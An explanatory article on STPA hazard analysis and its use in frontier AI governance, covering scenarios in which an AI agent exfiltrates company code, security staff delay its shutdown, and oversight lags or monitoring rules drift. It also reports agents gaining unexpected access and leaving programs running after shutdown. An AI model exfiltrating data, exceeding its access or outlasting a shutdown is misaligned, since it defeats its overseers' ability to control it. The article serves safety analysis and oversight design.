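# STPA hazard analysis applied to frontier AI development and governance

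## What is STPA, and how does it work?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, safety engineers at MIT, developed it for systems that mix hardware, software and people. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and online services, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the usual guide. Since 2025, a few researchers have also applied it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an early example, examines a single deployment scenario.

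### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of why accidents happen that Leveson presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). STAMP's central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, so an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

STPA departs from the usual engineering practice of taking a system apart, studying each piece and combining the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, that practice works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops, and if it is enough to examine their interactions two at a time. Older electromechanical machines nearly met these conditions, but systems with a lot of software and people supervising it generally do not.

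The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Leveson describes the accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The lander slowed itself with a parachute and then with descent engines, which its software had to cut as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the movement produced brief false signals. This noise was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps (Leveson suggests in the Handbook) because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. Although the legs and the software both met their specifications, the software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines with the spacecraft still about 40 metres up.

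Retellings often leave out that this account is a reconstruction. The lander was designed to send no telemetry during its descent, a choice discussed in a separate entry in the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board found the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling, but without flight data to confirm it, other causes remain possible, as a witness told Congress in testimony that SpaceNews published as *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The design flaw existed whether or not it destroyed the spacecraft.

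More reliable parts would not have helped, because the parts were already reliable. Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety because a chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. STAMP focuses on enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft in flight, rather than preventing failures. An accident means that the controls on the system were inadequate to keep it within those constraints. Component failure is one of several ways control can fail. Leveson and Thomas also interpret "control" very broadly, to include mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulations and company incentive structures. This lets analysts use the same method on a brake and on an organisation.

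### The four steps

The Handbook's main worked example is an airliner's wheel brakes. A computer, the Brake System Control Unit, can apply the brakes automatically after landing if the pilots have armed it.

The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as death or injury, damage to an aircraft, or a failed mission. Analysts then derive hazards from these losses. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Separating hazards from losses focuses the analysis on what designers can control. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards short, usually no more than seven to ten, and not naming components in it. An analyst who lists "brake failure"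 as a hazard can miss accidents in which the brakes work.

For the airliner, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A narrower version is that it decelerates too little after landing. Analysts then invert each hazard into a safety constraint: the aircraft must decelerate at no less than a given rate within a given number of seconds of touchdown. (Leveson and Thomas leave the numbers open, since at this stage the engineers may not have them yet.)

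In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In the diagram, the pilots are above the brake computer. They arm it, switch it off if it behaves abnormally, and can bypass it and brake by hand. The computer is above the hydraulic brakes and receives wheel speeds and a signal that there is weight on the wheels.

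Each of these controllers has a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. A pilot's process model is a set of beliefs, and a computer's is a set of stored values. Analysts also use the process model to work out which feedback a controller needs. For example, a computer that brakes on landing must hold the correct value for "landed", so it needs the weight-on-wheels signal or something equivalent. Sometimes the map alone exposes a problem, such as a controller that must decide without the information it needs, or a warning that goes to someone who has no power to act on it. An arrow on the map means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is true.

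Next, the analysts check every command on the map for four types of unsafe control action. A command is unsafe if, in some context, it leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrongly given, mistimed or of the wrong duration.

| Type | Example for the "brake" command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The pilots have armed the computer, but it does not brake during the landing roll |
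| The controller gives the command when it should not, or gives it wrongly | The computer brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes too weakly after landing |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The computer brakes too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry must include the context, because nobody would build a command that was always dangerous. Braking slows the aircraft, which is useful after landing but harmful during takeoff. Analysts record an unsafe control action even if a backup exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the backup also fails. They then turn each entry into a constraint on the controller, such as "the computer must not brake during a normal takeoff."

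Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This claim covers only the types, so a team can check every command against all four and still miss a context in which a command is dangerous.

The last step is to find loss scenarios, accounts of the causes that lead to an unsafe control action or that stop a correct command from working. Practitioners found this harder to do systematically than filling in the table, and one complaint was that it felt ad hoc. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with four classes of scenario, one for each part of the control loop. Suppose that the aircraft has landed and is not slowing down:

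- Wrong decision with correct feedback. The signals show that the aircraft has landed, but the computer sends no brake command because its program assumes that an earlier command has already taken effect.
- Wrong decision from bad feedback. The aircraft is on the ground and the touchdown signal does not arrive. On a wet runway, for instance, the wheels can skim over the water and spin too slowly to register a landing.
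- Correct command not carried out. The computer sends the command, and a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator, the device that works the brakes.
- Process that does not respond. The command arrives and the brakes engage, but the aircraft keeps moving because its wheels are sliding on water.

Water on the runway can cause problems at two points in the control loop. It can keep the computer from detecting the landing, and it can make the wheels slide even when the computer commands braking. A better touchdown sensor would help with the first problem but not the second. Analysts also look for the reverse case, in which the controller gives no command but the process acts as if it had. For example, a faulty hydraulic valve could apply the brakes during takeoff.

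A scenario can fit more than one category. When an aircraft's anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero, and the computer may then wrongly register the aircraft as stopped. Leveson and Thomas list this in the Handbook as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. It looks more like bad feedback under Thomas's later wording, where the test is whether the feedback showed the true state of the aircraft. The label probably matters little as long as the analysis includes the scenario.

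Within each class, the analysts must look for causes that involve a failure and for causes that do not. To illustrate the second kind, Thomas returns to the Mars Polar Lander and considers how its sensor could indicate touchdown while the lander is still in the air. If the sensor has not failed, it must have picked up a vibration above its trigger level. An engineer who knows the hardware could identify possible sources, such as the legs unfolding or the jolt of the parachute. To prevent the error, the designers could make the software ignore touchdown signals until late in the descent or filter out very short ones, or they could choose a sensor that does not rely on vibration. Thomas built this example after the crash had been explained, so it illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence that a team in the 1990s would have followed it.

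Much of the work in this step comes from detail, which Thomas limits by working from the top down. Analysts first write a few broad scenarios and look for fixes at that level, such as an extra feedback signal or a change in who is responsible for what. In an earlier version of the tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas has them add detail only where they have not yet found a solution. Thomas says the formal classes bring more rules and take longer to teach, and it is unclear whether they slow the analysis itself.

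### How the starting point differs from older methods

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components and work out how each could fail and what would follow. The method tends to miss accidents caused by several factors in combination, or by components that are all working.

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and traces it back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, often with a probability attached to each. It tends to miss flawed requirements and design errors, which are not random and have no failure rate. A skilled analyst could add "software cuts the engines early" to a fault tree, but the method gives little help in thinking of it.

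A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended behaviour of a design and examines what happens if some quantity deviates from it, for example if there is too much flow through a pipe, or none. It tends to miss cases in which the intended behaviour is itself dangerous.

According to Thomas, the safety assessment of the Mars Polar Lander relied on methods like fault trees and a close relative of FMEA, and it overlooked a missing requirement that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. Leveson and Thomas, who are not neutral on this question, report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and more. But the basic STPA procedure produces scenarios and constraints without estimating how likely any of the scenarios are, whereas a fault tree can produce a number, such as one failure per ten million flight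 hours, that a manager can compare with a target. Leveson replies that such numbers cannot be known for software-heavy systems anyway, and that people are very bad at guessing the likelihood of unusual events.

On 25 March 2025, the engineering body SAE International issued a formal standard for STPA, J3307, the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It sets the terminology, steps and expected deliverables, and it covers organisational processes and regulators as well as physical products. The MIT STAMP Workshop presentation *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) explains that a companion document, J3187, covers how to carry out the steps. Contracts and regulations that require STPA can now cite J3307. Compliance shows that a team did the analysis properly, but not that it found everything that matters.

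### What a frontier safety framework is

AI developers organise much of their own safety work around a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of the developer's models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The developer picks a few routes to very severe harm, typically including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets one or more capability thresholds for each. A threshold describes a level of ability at which a model would add seriously to the danger, for instance by giving a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests its models as they improve. Ordinary safeguards are enough while a model stays below the threshold. Once it reaches the threshold, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that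 block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Depending on the framework, these may have to be in place before release or before development continues. The analysis therefore starts from what the model can do, whereas STPA starts from a loss and the people and programs whose job is to prevent it.

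## What did Simon Mylius find at the level of a single AI deployment?

A developer has to decide which dangers to worry about before it can set a capability threshold. During a 2025 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Simon Mylius examined how developers make that decision. He is a safety engineer by background, with 13 years of work on hydrogen and high-voltage vehicle systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Simon Mylius*. In his paper, published in June 2025, he begins by criticising the developers' frameworks for describing workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards.

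For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Meta's framework in which the company plans to host workshops with experts, look for new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and design tests for any it finds. The passage covers who takes part but not how they search, so an outsider can't tell whether a danger is absent from the results because the experts ruled it out or because nobody thought of it.

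Other developers' policies have a similar gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists nine elements that recur across twelve companies' policies, and a method for finding hazards is not one of them. (Developers may have methods that they don't publish. Mylius's complaint is about what they describe.)

The gap matters most for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case can fail because of a danger it omits, even if it addresses every danger it lists. In *STPA & AI Control*, a talk given three months before the paper, Mylius (2025) said he wanted to find out how someone building a safety case can be very confident that it covers everything important.

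### A hypothetical company and one kind of theft

Mylius took his scenario from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, which Korbak and colleagues published in early 2025. "AI control" here means safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them, which differs from what STPA means by "control". In the scenario, a hypothetical AI company uses an AI agent for internal research, and the danger is that the agent sends the company's sensitive code to outsiders.

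He drew the system boundary around the company and mapped 14 entities inside it, a mixture of people, teams, programs and the agent. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, which is more hazards than Leveson and Thomas advise. He then analyzed only one loss, the loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to someone outside the company. The analysis covers only the deployment phase, so it does not examine how the company trained the agent.

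Korbak and colleagues had already named the danger, so STPA could add only an account of how the safeguards against it might fail. Mylius defends this narrow focus. He argues that if a company has already identified a hazard of particular concern through threat modelling, its safety work should concentrate on preventing that hazard rather than on covering everything.

### The shutdown command

One command on Mylius's map lets the company's security staff shut down the deployment. The four types of unsafe control action give four ways in which this command could be unsafe:

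- The staff do not shut the agent down, although it is trying to steal code.
- They shut it down needlessly, when it is doing nothing wrong.
- They detect the theft but shut the agent down too late.
- They keep it shut down for too long, after the danger has passed.

A needless or overlong shutdown interrupts the company's research, even though it doesn't leak any code. Staff who have been through a few false alarms may also hesitate when an alarm is real.

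Mylius works out a loss scenario for the late shutdown. The security staff detect an attempt to steal code while the agent is working on high-priority research. The company is under commercial pressure to finish, so the staff delay the shutdown and monitor the agent more closely, and the theft succeeds. Mylius adds that the episode sets a precedent, because people in the company have seen business priorities override the security protocol.

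He gives four causes for the delay. The company has conflicting goals, because it wants fast research but also wants its staff to follow a protocol that would stop the research. The staff have a flawed process model: they believe that letting the agent finish while they watch it more closely is a "controlled risk" and will be enough to prevent the theft. They also lack the authority to enforce a shutdown if the heads of research resist. And the people making the decision underestimate the damage the theft could do compared with the harm from delaying the research.

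These causes need different fixes. Training could correct the staff's belief that closer monitoring is enough, but it would not give them the power to overrule a research director. A rule granting that power would do little if they still held that belief, because they would never use it. The causes also don't all have to be present at once. A team that believes in the "controlled risk" approach won't try to order a shutdown, so it won't find out that it lacks the authority.

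In Thomas's scheme for sorting loss scenarios, this one is a wrong decision with correct feedback. The detection system gave the staff the information they needed, so a better detector would not have helped. This is probably the most useful point in the example, because people naturally respond to a theft by improving detection.

A late warning can also make a shutdown come too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company and, like Mylius, identified the problem of a stop command that arrives too late. They list "procedural delay", in which the organisation takes too long to decide, separately from a signal that is delayed or lost on its way to the person who needs it. Their work only weakly confirms Mylius's finding, because they used the same method on a similar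 imaginary company and he commented on their work.

An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). This is a real case of the missing signal, because a company can't order a timely shutdown in response to a breach it doesn't know it caused.

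OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a system for stopping models quickly, and reports that a model's output stops 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. The system is a good answer to a shutdown command that fails to get through. In Mylius's scenario, however, the delay comes before anyone decides to intervene, and the 35-second figure doesn't include that time.

Some of OpenAI's other measures relate more closely to his four causes. In September 2026 the company published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which treat full safety cases as a goal. 卜 summarises the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each senior leader who reviews a safety case can veto the training run, which bears on the lack of authority. The leaders' performance reviews take safety into account, which bears on the conflicting goals.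 A training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The automatic pause would guard against a team missing the alert, but not necessarily against Mylius's scenario, in which staff saw the problem and decided to wait. In addition, the guidelines are for training runs, while his example concerns an agent already in use.

Mylius worked out three more loss scenarios: a safeguard fails because of a software bug, a human reviewer approves work that should have looked suspicious, and monitoring misses the misuse of permitted access.

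### How much the comparison shows

Mylius concludes from these four examples that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compares his results with the safety case sketch and finds that his analysis makes explicit several factors the safety case would need to address. He does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

The comparison is weak evidence of what STPA itself contributed. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so they may have known of causes they left out. There was also no control group, such as a second team studying the same scenario for the same amount of time without STPA. An experienced manager might well have thought of commercial pressure in an afternoon without using STPA.

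Mylius also had no data from a real company. His scenario shows that security staff could lack the authority to stop an agent, but not whether they do at Anthropic, OpenAI or anywhere else, or how often commercial pressure delays a shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues had the same problem a year later and declined to rank their hazards because the operational data they needed were not public.

Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the fellowship, co-authored the safety case sketch, and Thomas was among the paper's reviewers. Their involvement makes a basic misreading of the sketch or of STPA less likely, but it does not replace an independent test.

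### Links to safety cases and governance

Mylius presents STPA as an addition to what developers already do, and describes 14 governance processes that its results could inform. The simplest use is to check whether a safety case addresses each loss scenario. If the safety case for the hypothetical company assumes that staff will shut the agent down when they detect a theft, the late-shutdown scenario shows that this assumption needs support.

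Identifying unsafe control actions can show where a company needs an emergency procedure. If a shutdown could come too late, the company needs a procedure that settles in advance who gives the order and how quickly. Unsafe control actions can also reveal missing feedback. If a program sends a command and gets no sign of whether it worked, the company may need monitoring at that point, or in some cases outside scrutiny.

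Some loss scenarios depend on what the model can do, so Mylius suggests that the analysis could also show where a company needs a capability threshold. For example, an agent can talk a reviewer into approving bad work only if it is persuasive enough. A company that relies on human reviewers would have a reason to test for persuasion, even if its framework started from weapons and cyberattacks.

Information can also flow into an STPA. A developer's threat models can set its scope, and results from the developer's model tests can correct what controllers believe about the model. Reports of real incidents can support or contradict the loss scenarios. Mylius also proposes that companies share their scenarios with governments, which could use them to plan for serious incidents and run exercises.

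Most of these links are a line or two each, and he says that they need further investigation and worked examples. He develops the one to safety cases furthest, in an appendix that sets out a chain of claims from losses down to evidence. Applied to the shutdown command, the chain might run like this:

1. The agent is safe to use for internal research at this company.
2. That is true if the company prevents each loss on its list, including the loss of intellectual property.
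3. The company prevents that loss by preventing the hazards that lead to it, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside.
4. Specific control actions prevent this hazard, and shutting down the agent is one of them.
5. The shutdown command could be unsafe in certain ways, and one is that it comes too late.
6. It could come too late because of certain loss scenarios, and one is that staff delay under commercial pressure.
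7. The company has dealt with that scenario, and here is the evidence.

The last line might point to a written rule that lets security staff stop the agent without anyone's approval, together with records of drills in which they did so. (The rule and the drills are illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

People can trace the chain in both directions. If the company reorganises its security team, for example, someone can find the claims that depended on the old arrangement and revise only those. Mylius expects this to make a safety case easier to keep up to date than one written as continuous text.

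He also thinks the pattern can give confidence that a safety case has missed no causes, which seems too strong. Each step down the chain relies on a list, and only one of those lists, the four types of unsafe control action, is arguably complete. If the analysts never think of a loss scenario, step 6 has one fewer entry and nothing in the chain shows that it is missing. Mylius's own demonstration develops the chain below only one of its six losses.

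### The proposed pilot

Mylius recommends that developers name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks so outsiders can judge it. He proposes a small pilot for companies without a structured method.

The company would choose one threat model that worries it and assign one or two people to analyze it. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA in a few weeks. The analysts would interview people who know the system and its deployment well, which would supply the real information his own study lacked. They would then draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The company would compare these with the risks its current techniques had identified. For anything new, it would assess the impact, develop a fix, and repeat the analysis to see whether the fix worked. It would also compare the cost of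 the exercise with the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses involved.

Mylius expects language models to take over some of this work, because STPA divides it into small steps that leave a record for people to check. Carlucci and colleagues have since used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios the analysts consider.

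The pilot would show whether STPA finds anything useful at a real company, which nobody knew in 2025. It would not show that the findings were due to STPA, because the analysts would be re-examining a danger their colleagues had already studied, and a second look tends to find something new with any method or none. A company could control for this cheaply by giving another pair of analysts the same threat model, access and number of weeks, and letting them work however they liked.

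## What gaps appear when training, deployment and governance are drawn as control loops?

In Mylius's shutdown example, the delay occurred partly because the security staff could not overrule the heads of research. Outsiders can check who holds that power at a real company only from what the company publishes. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used such material to draw the control structure of a generic developer that uses an AI coding agent internally. Their sources were the safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the safety documents issued with a new model) of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the laws that apply to these companies.

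### Reading safety frameworks as a design

Carlucci and colleagues used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a variant of STPA that C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA is for systems that exist only as a description of who will control what, and with what feedback. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. Anything missing from the description counts as a finding. AI developers don't publish this kind of description in one place, so the researchers wrote one from public sources.

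They then made two passes. In the first, they used only the companies' own documents and enacted law, and recorded an absence where these didn't answer a question about governance. In the second, they compared the requirements from the first pass with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They treat every "unknown" as something a developer should disclose.

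The resulting model has 15 controllers: six human roles, five AI systems that watch or check the agent, and four pieces of infrastructure, such as the sandbox (a restricted environment in which the agent runs). The model includes 21 control relationships, and the analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

Developers publish a lot about their day-to-day safeguards. Most of the gaps at that level are about whether a safeguard is strong enough, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. Much less is public about who sets the rules, and Carlucci and colleagues found three patterns there.

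Four duties have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if the threat is imminent, 24 hours

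The risk assessment and the incident reports are legal duties, so an outsider might expect at least those two to have a public owner.

The next pattern is that the developers describe safeguards that enforce a policy but do not name anyone who writes and updates the rules behind them. These safeguards are the allowlist (commands the agent may run without asking), the access controls, the sandbox and the automated tests for security-relevant code. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve many small relaxations of the rules without anyone judging their combined effect.

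Lastly, a named safety executive can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but no one in the public record has the specific job of pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls. The same executive does have a general power to restrict, since the paper's list of control relationships says they can "authorise or restrict" capability levels, training intensity and the scope of deployment. The public record also shows no feedback channel for five of the 21 relationships, including both of this executive's powers. Someone who approves an early deployment needs feedback on how it is going to know when to end it.

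These findings rest on the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing owners may exist inside the companies. For example, a company might have a duty officer who can stop any model at any hour but not mention the role in its published framework. Carlucci and colleagues don't accuse anyone of negligence, but they call for disclosure because a regulator can't check an arrangement it can't see.

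### The stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much smaller diagram with three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the coding agent. The agent writes code and runs commands, and the engineer and the safety staff can each shut down a running copy of it. One unsafe control action is the safety staff shutting down a copy only after it has produced something harmful.

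According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that human review of its internal coding agents had a delay of about 30 minutes. They count this delay from the end of an interaction, so it doesn't include the time the agent spent working.

They don't convert the delay into a number of actions, but we can do so by assuming a speed. Suppose the agent takes one action, such as editing a file or running a command, every ten seconds. Suppose also that it does something suspicious at the start of a task and begins the next task as soon as it finishes.

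| Length of the task | Actions during the task | Actions during the 30-minute wait | Total before a human looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| 8 hours | 2,880 | 180 | 3,060 |

The speed is a guess, and halving it would halve every number in the table but leave the proportions unchanged. With an eight-hour task, reviewers who responded instantly at the end would prevent only 6% of those actions. Anthropic has described agents working on tasks that last hours or a day, so for such work, checking the agent partway through would help more than reviewing it faster afterwards. OpenAI's Control Room takes 35 seconds from decision to halt, which would add only three or four actions to any of these totals.

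The totals partly overstate the danger because some safeguards act sooner. Automated classifiers can block single actions during the most autonomous work, and a person normally reviews code before it enters the shared codebase. But the totals also partly understate the danger, because human reviewers see only a minority of cases (roughly thirty summaries a week at Anthropic) and most sessions get no human review.

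A stop command can also shut down an agent without preventing the harm. Carlucci and colleagues include scenarios in which automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, or in which programs that the agent started keep running after it is shut down. In Thomas's scheme, these are cases where the command arrives but the process does not respond as it should. A faster shutdown would not fix them, and the company would also need a way to undo the agent's work. One of the paper's safety constraints is that if the agent works faster than its overseers can follow, the system must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. The company would then lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent.

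### Sound controls that drift

Even a well-designed set of controls can weaken through ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with a separate method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. FRAM analysts map the activities that make up a piece of work and ask what happens if several vary at once, each within its normal range.

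One of the resulting patterns starts with the people who set the agent's permissions, alert thresholds and code review rules. Over some months, they grant exceptions to engineers who need them and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the agent submits more and more code, and nobody revises the agent's instructions after a model upgrade. Each choice is reasonable at the time, but all of them come from the same pressures and loosen control.

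Suppose the agent then writes a change that opens an unneeded network connection. Originally, the sandbox would have blocked the connection, a monitor would have flagged it, and a reviewer would have asked about it. Now the sandbox has an exception, the monitoring rule is gone, and the reviewer has forty other changes to read. The company still has three layers of defence on paper. This is also why it is dangerous to have nobody responsible for the rules behind the safeguards, since the person in that role would be the one to notice the combined effect of these changes.

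It is unknown whether such drift is happening at any developer. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually do their work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work is supposed to be done. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to get around the controls, which may not hold for a capable agent. The researchers suggest figures that would reveal drift, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Developers would publish these in aggregate and show the details to an auditor in confidence.

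### Causes higher up

Regulators and company leaders sit above the staff who run a model, and their decisions shape which limits the staff enforce. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways human control over an AI system could fail, several of which begin at this level.

The constraints may be missing. AI development can outpace regulation, or a regulator may issue guidance too vague for a company to turn into a working rule. Governments and companies may also agree that a limit is needed but not on where to set it, because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

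Another cause is dependence, where the people in charge see that they should take a system offline but don't because the company's revenue or an essential service relies on it. Barrett and colleagues add a related case, in which decision-makers have put so much money and reputation into a project that they resist seeing the problem. Dependence of this sort could prevent a shutdown altogether, whereas the commercial pressure in Mylius's example delayed one by hours or days.

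The third cause is a quiet period. A government or company introduces a safeguard, no accident follows, and people conclude that they never needed it. The safeguard may have prevented an accident, or they may have been lucky. Either way, the lack of accidents looks like evidence for relaxing the safeguard, and competitors with looser safeguards add to the pressure. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls, and a formal check before any change to the system, so that people have evidence besides the accident record.

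The team identified these possible causes by reasoning and does not count how often they occur. The detailed analysis covers only an AI system's operation, and treats regulators and executives as outside influences on a single control loop. Nobody seems to have analysed the regulator's commands and feedback as Carlucci and colleagues did for a company's.

### Training is the least studied loop

Training can be drawn as a control loop too. Developers choose the data and rewards, decide whether a run continues, and use tests and monitoring to learn how the model has changed. Continuing a run after a serious alarm could be an unsafe control action. But Mylius, Barrett and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues all studied models in use, and there seems to be no published STPA of a frontier model's training run. The nearest work concerns other kinds of AI system.

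Some of this work predates the interest in frontier developers. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the control loops to cover a machine-learning model's development as well as its operation, and tried this on a car's emergency braking system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) wrote a guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety. They based it on three case studies: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

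Missing feedback between teams was a recurring problem across the three cases. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, with no channel between the two groups. In the sepsis case, for example, the people preparing the data could include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model might then score well in tests by repeating what doctors had noticed, but add little as an early warning. This could happen even if both teams did their jobs competently.

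Rismani and colleagues also found it hard to draw the model itself as a set of controllers and commands, a problem that is greater for frontier models. Developers control a model's data and design but not what it learns, and sometimes they don't understand what it has learned.

Elif Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment* (2025) also applied STPA to the development of AI, according to Barrett and colleagues.

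*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to feed hazard analysis back into training. The researchers studied a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Because nobody can read the drone's decision rules off a diagram, they divided its mission into phases, listed the unsafe actions for each, and ran tests to find the conditions that produced them.

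In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test flights. Its success rate fell to 55% in a wind of 9 metres per second and to 40% at 18 metres per second. The still-air flights are more interesting, because the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its designers allowed, and the success rate didn't show this. Oddly, the paper still concludes that the drone is safe to use in conditions like these.

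Senczyszyn and colleagues then added training in gradually stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the retraining results to future work, so the last part of the loop, where the analysis makes the trained system safer, is untested. It is also unclear how well the approach would transfer to a language model, whose tasks don't divide into takeoff, avoidance and landing.

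### Who can stop a model, as of late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training fill part of this gap from the developer's side. OpenAI says a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports that the reviewers with a veto include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Someone who did not help write the safety case also looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

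In control terms, OpenAI has named the controllers for one command, stopping a training run, and given them two sources of feedback that may disagree. Giving several people a veto makes a dangerous run more likely to be stopped. It could also encourage each of them to leave the decision to the others, a loss scenario that Carlucci and colleagues call "diffusion of responsibility". OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when they came out.

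On 29 September, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after a growing number of reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the restart with stronger defences. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop a training run, a power much like one that Carlucci and colleagues had already recorded for their generic developer. It is weaker evidence about the power to withdraw a deployed model, for which they could not find an owner. A model still in training has no customers yet. Withdrawing one that thousands of people are using is a harder decision, and somebody may have to make it within minutes, based on an alert that might be false.

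Ownership is less clear for models already in use. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the decision to pause or restrict a model, even though their sources included version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies do name bodies that oversee safety. A 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The quoted passage lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", but doesn't specify who decides if the councils disagree or can't meet in time.

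Hazard analysis methods show less sign of change. In mid-2025, Mylius found no developer that described its methods in detail. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework draws on risk management standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, but a developer can follow a management standard without choosing a technique for finding hazards. The dissent report comes closer to such a technique because someone has to look for errors in the safety case, but a critic who starts from a finished argument may never think of a danger that it leaves out.

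## Does STPA find what other methods miss, and where does it fall short?

The best evidence that STPA finds overlooked hazards comes from Google, whose engineers first tried it in 2020 and have since applied it to several live systems. This work is about keeping online services running, so it is only indirectly relevant to frontier AI.

### What Google's engineers found

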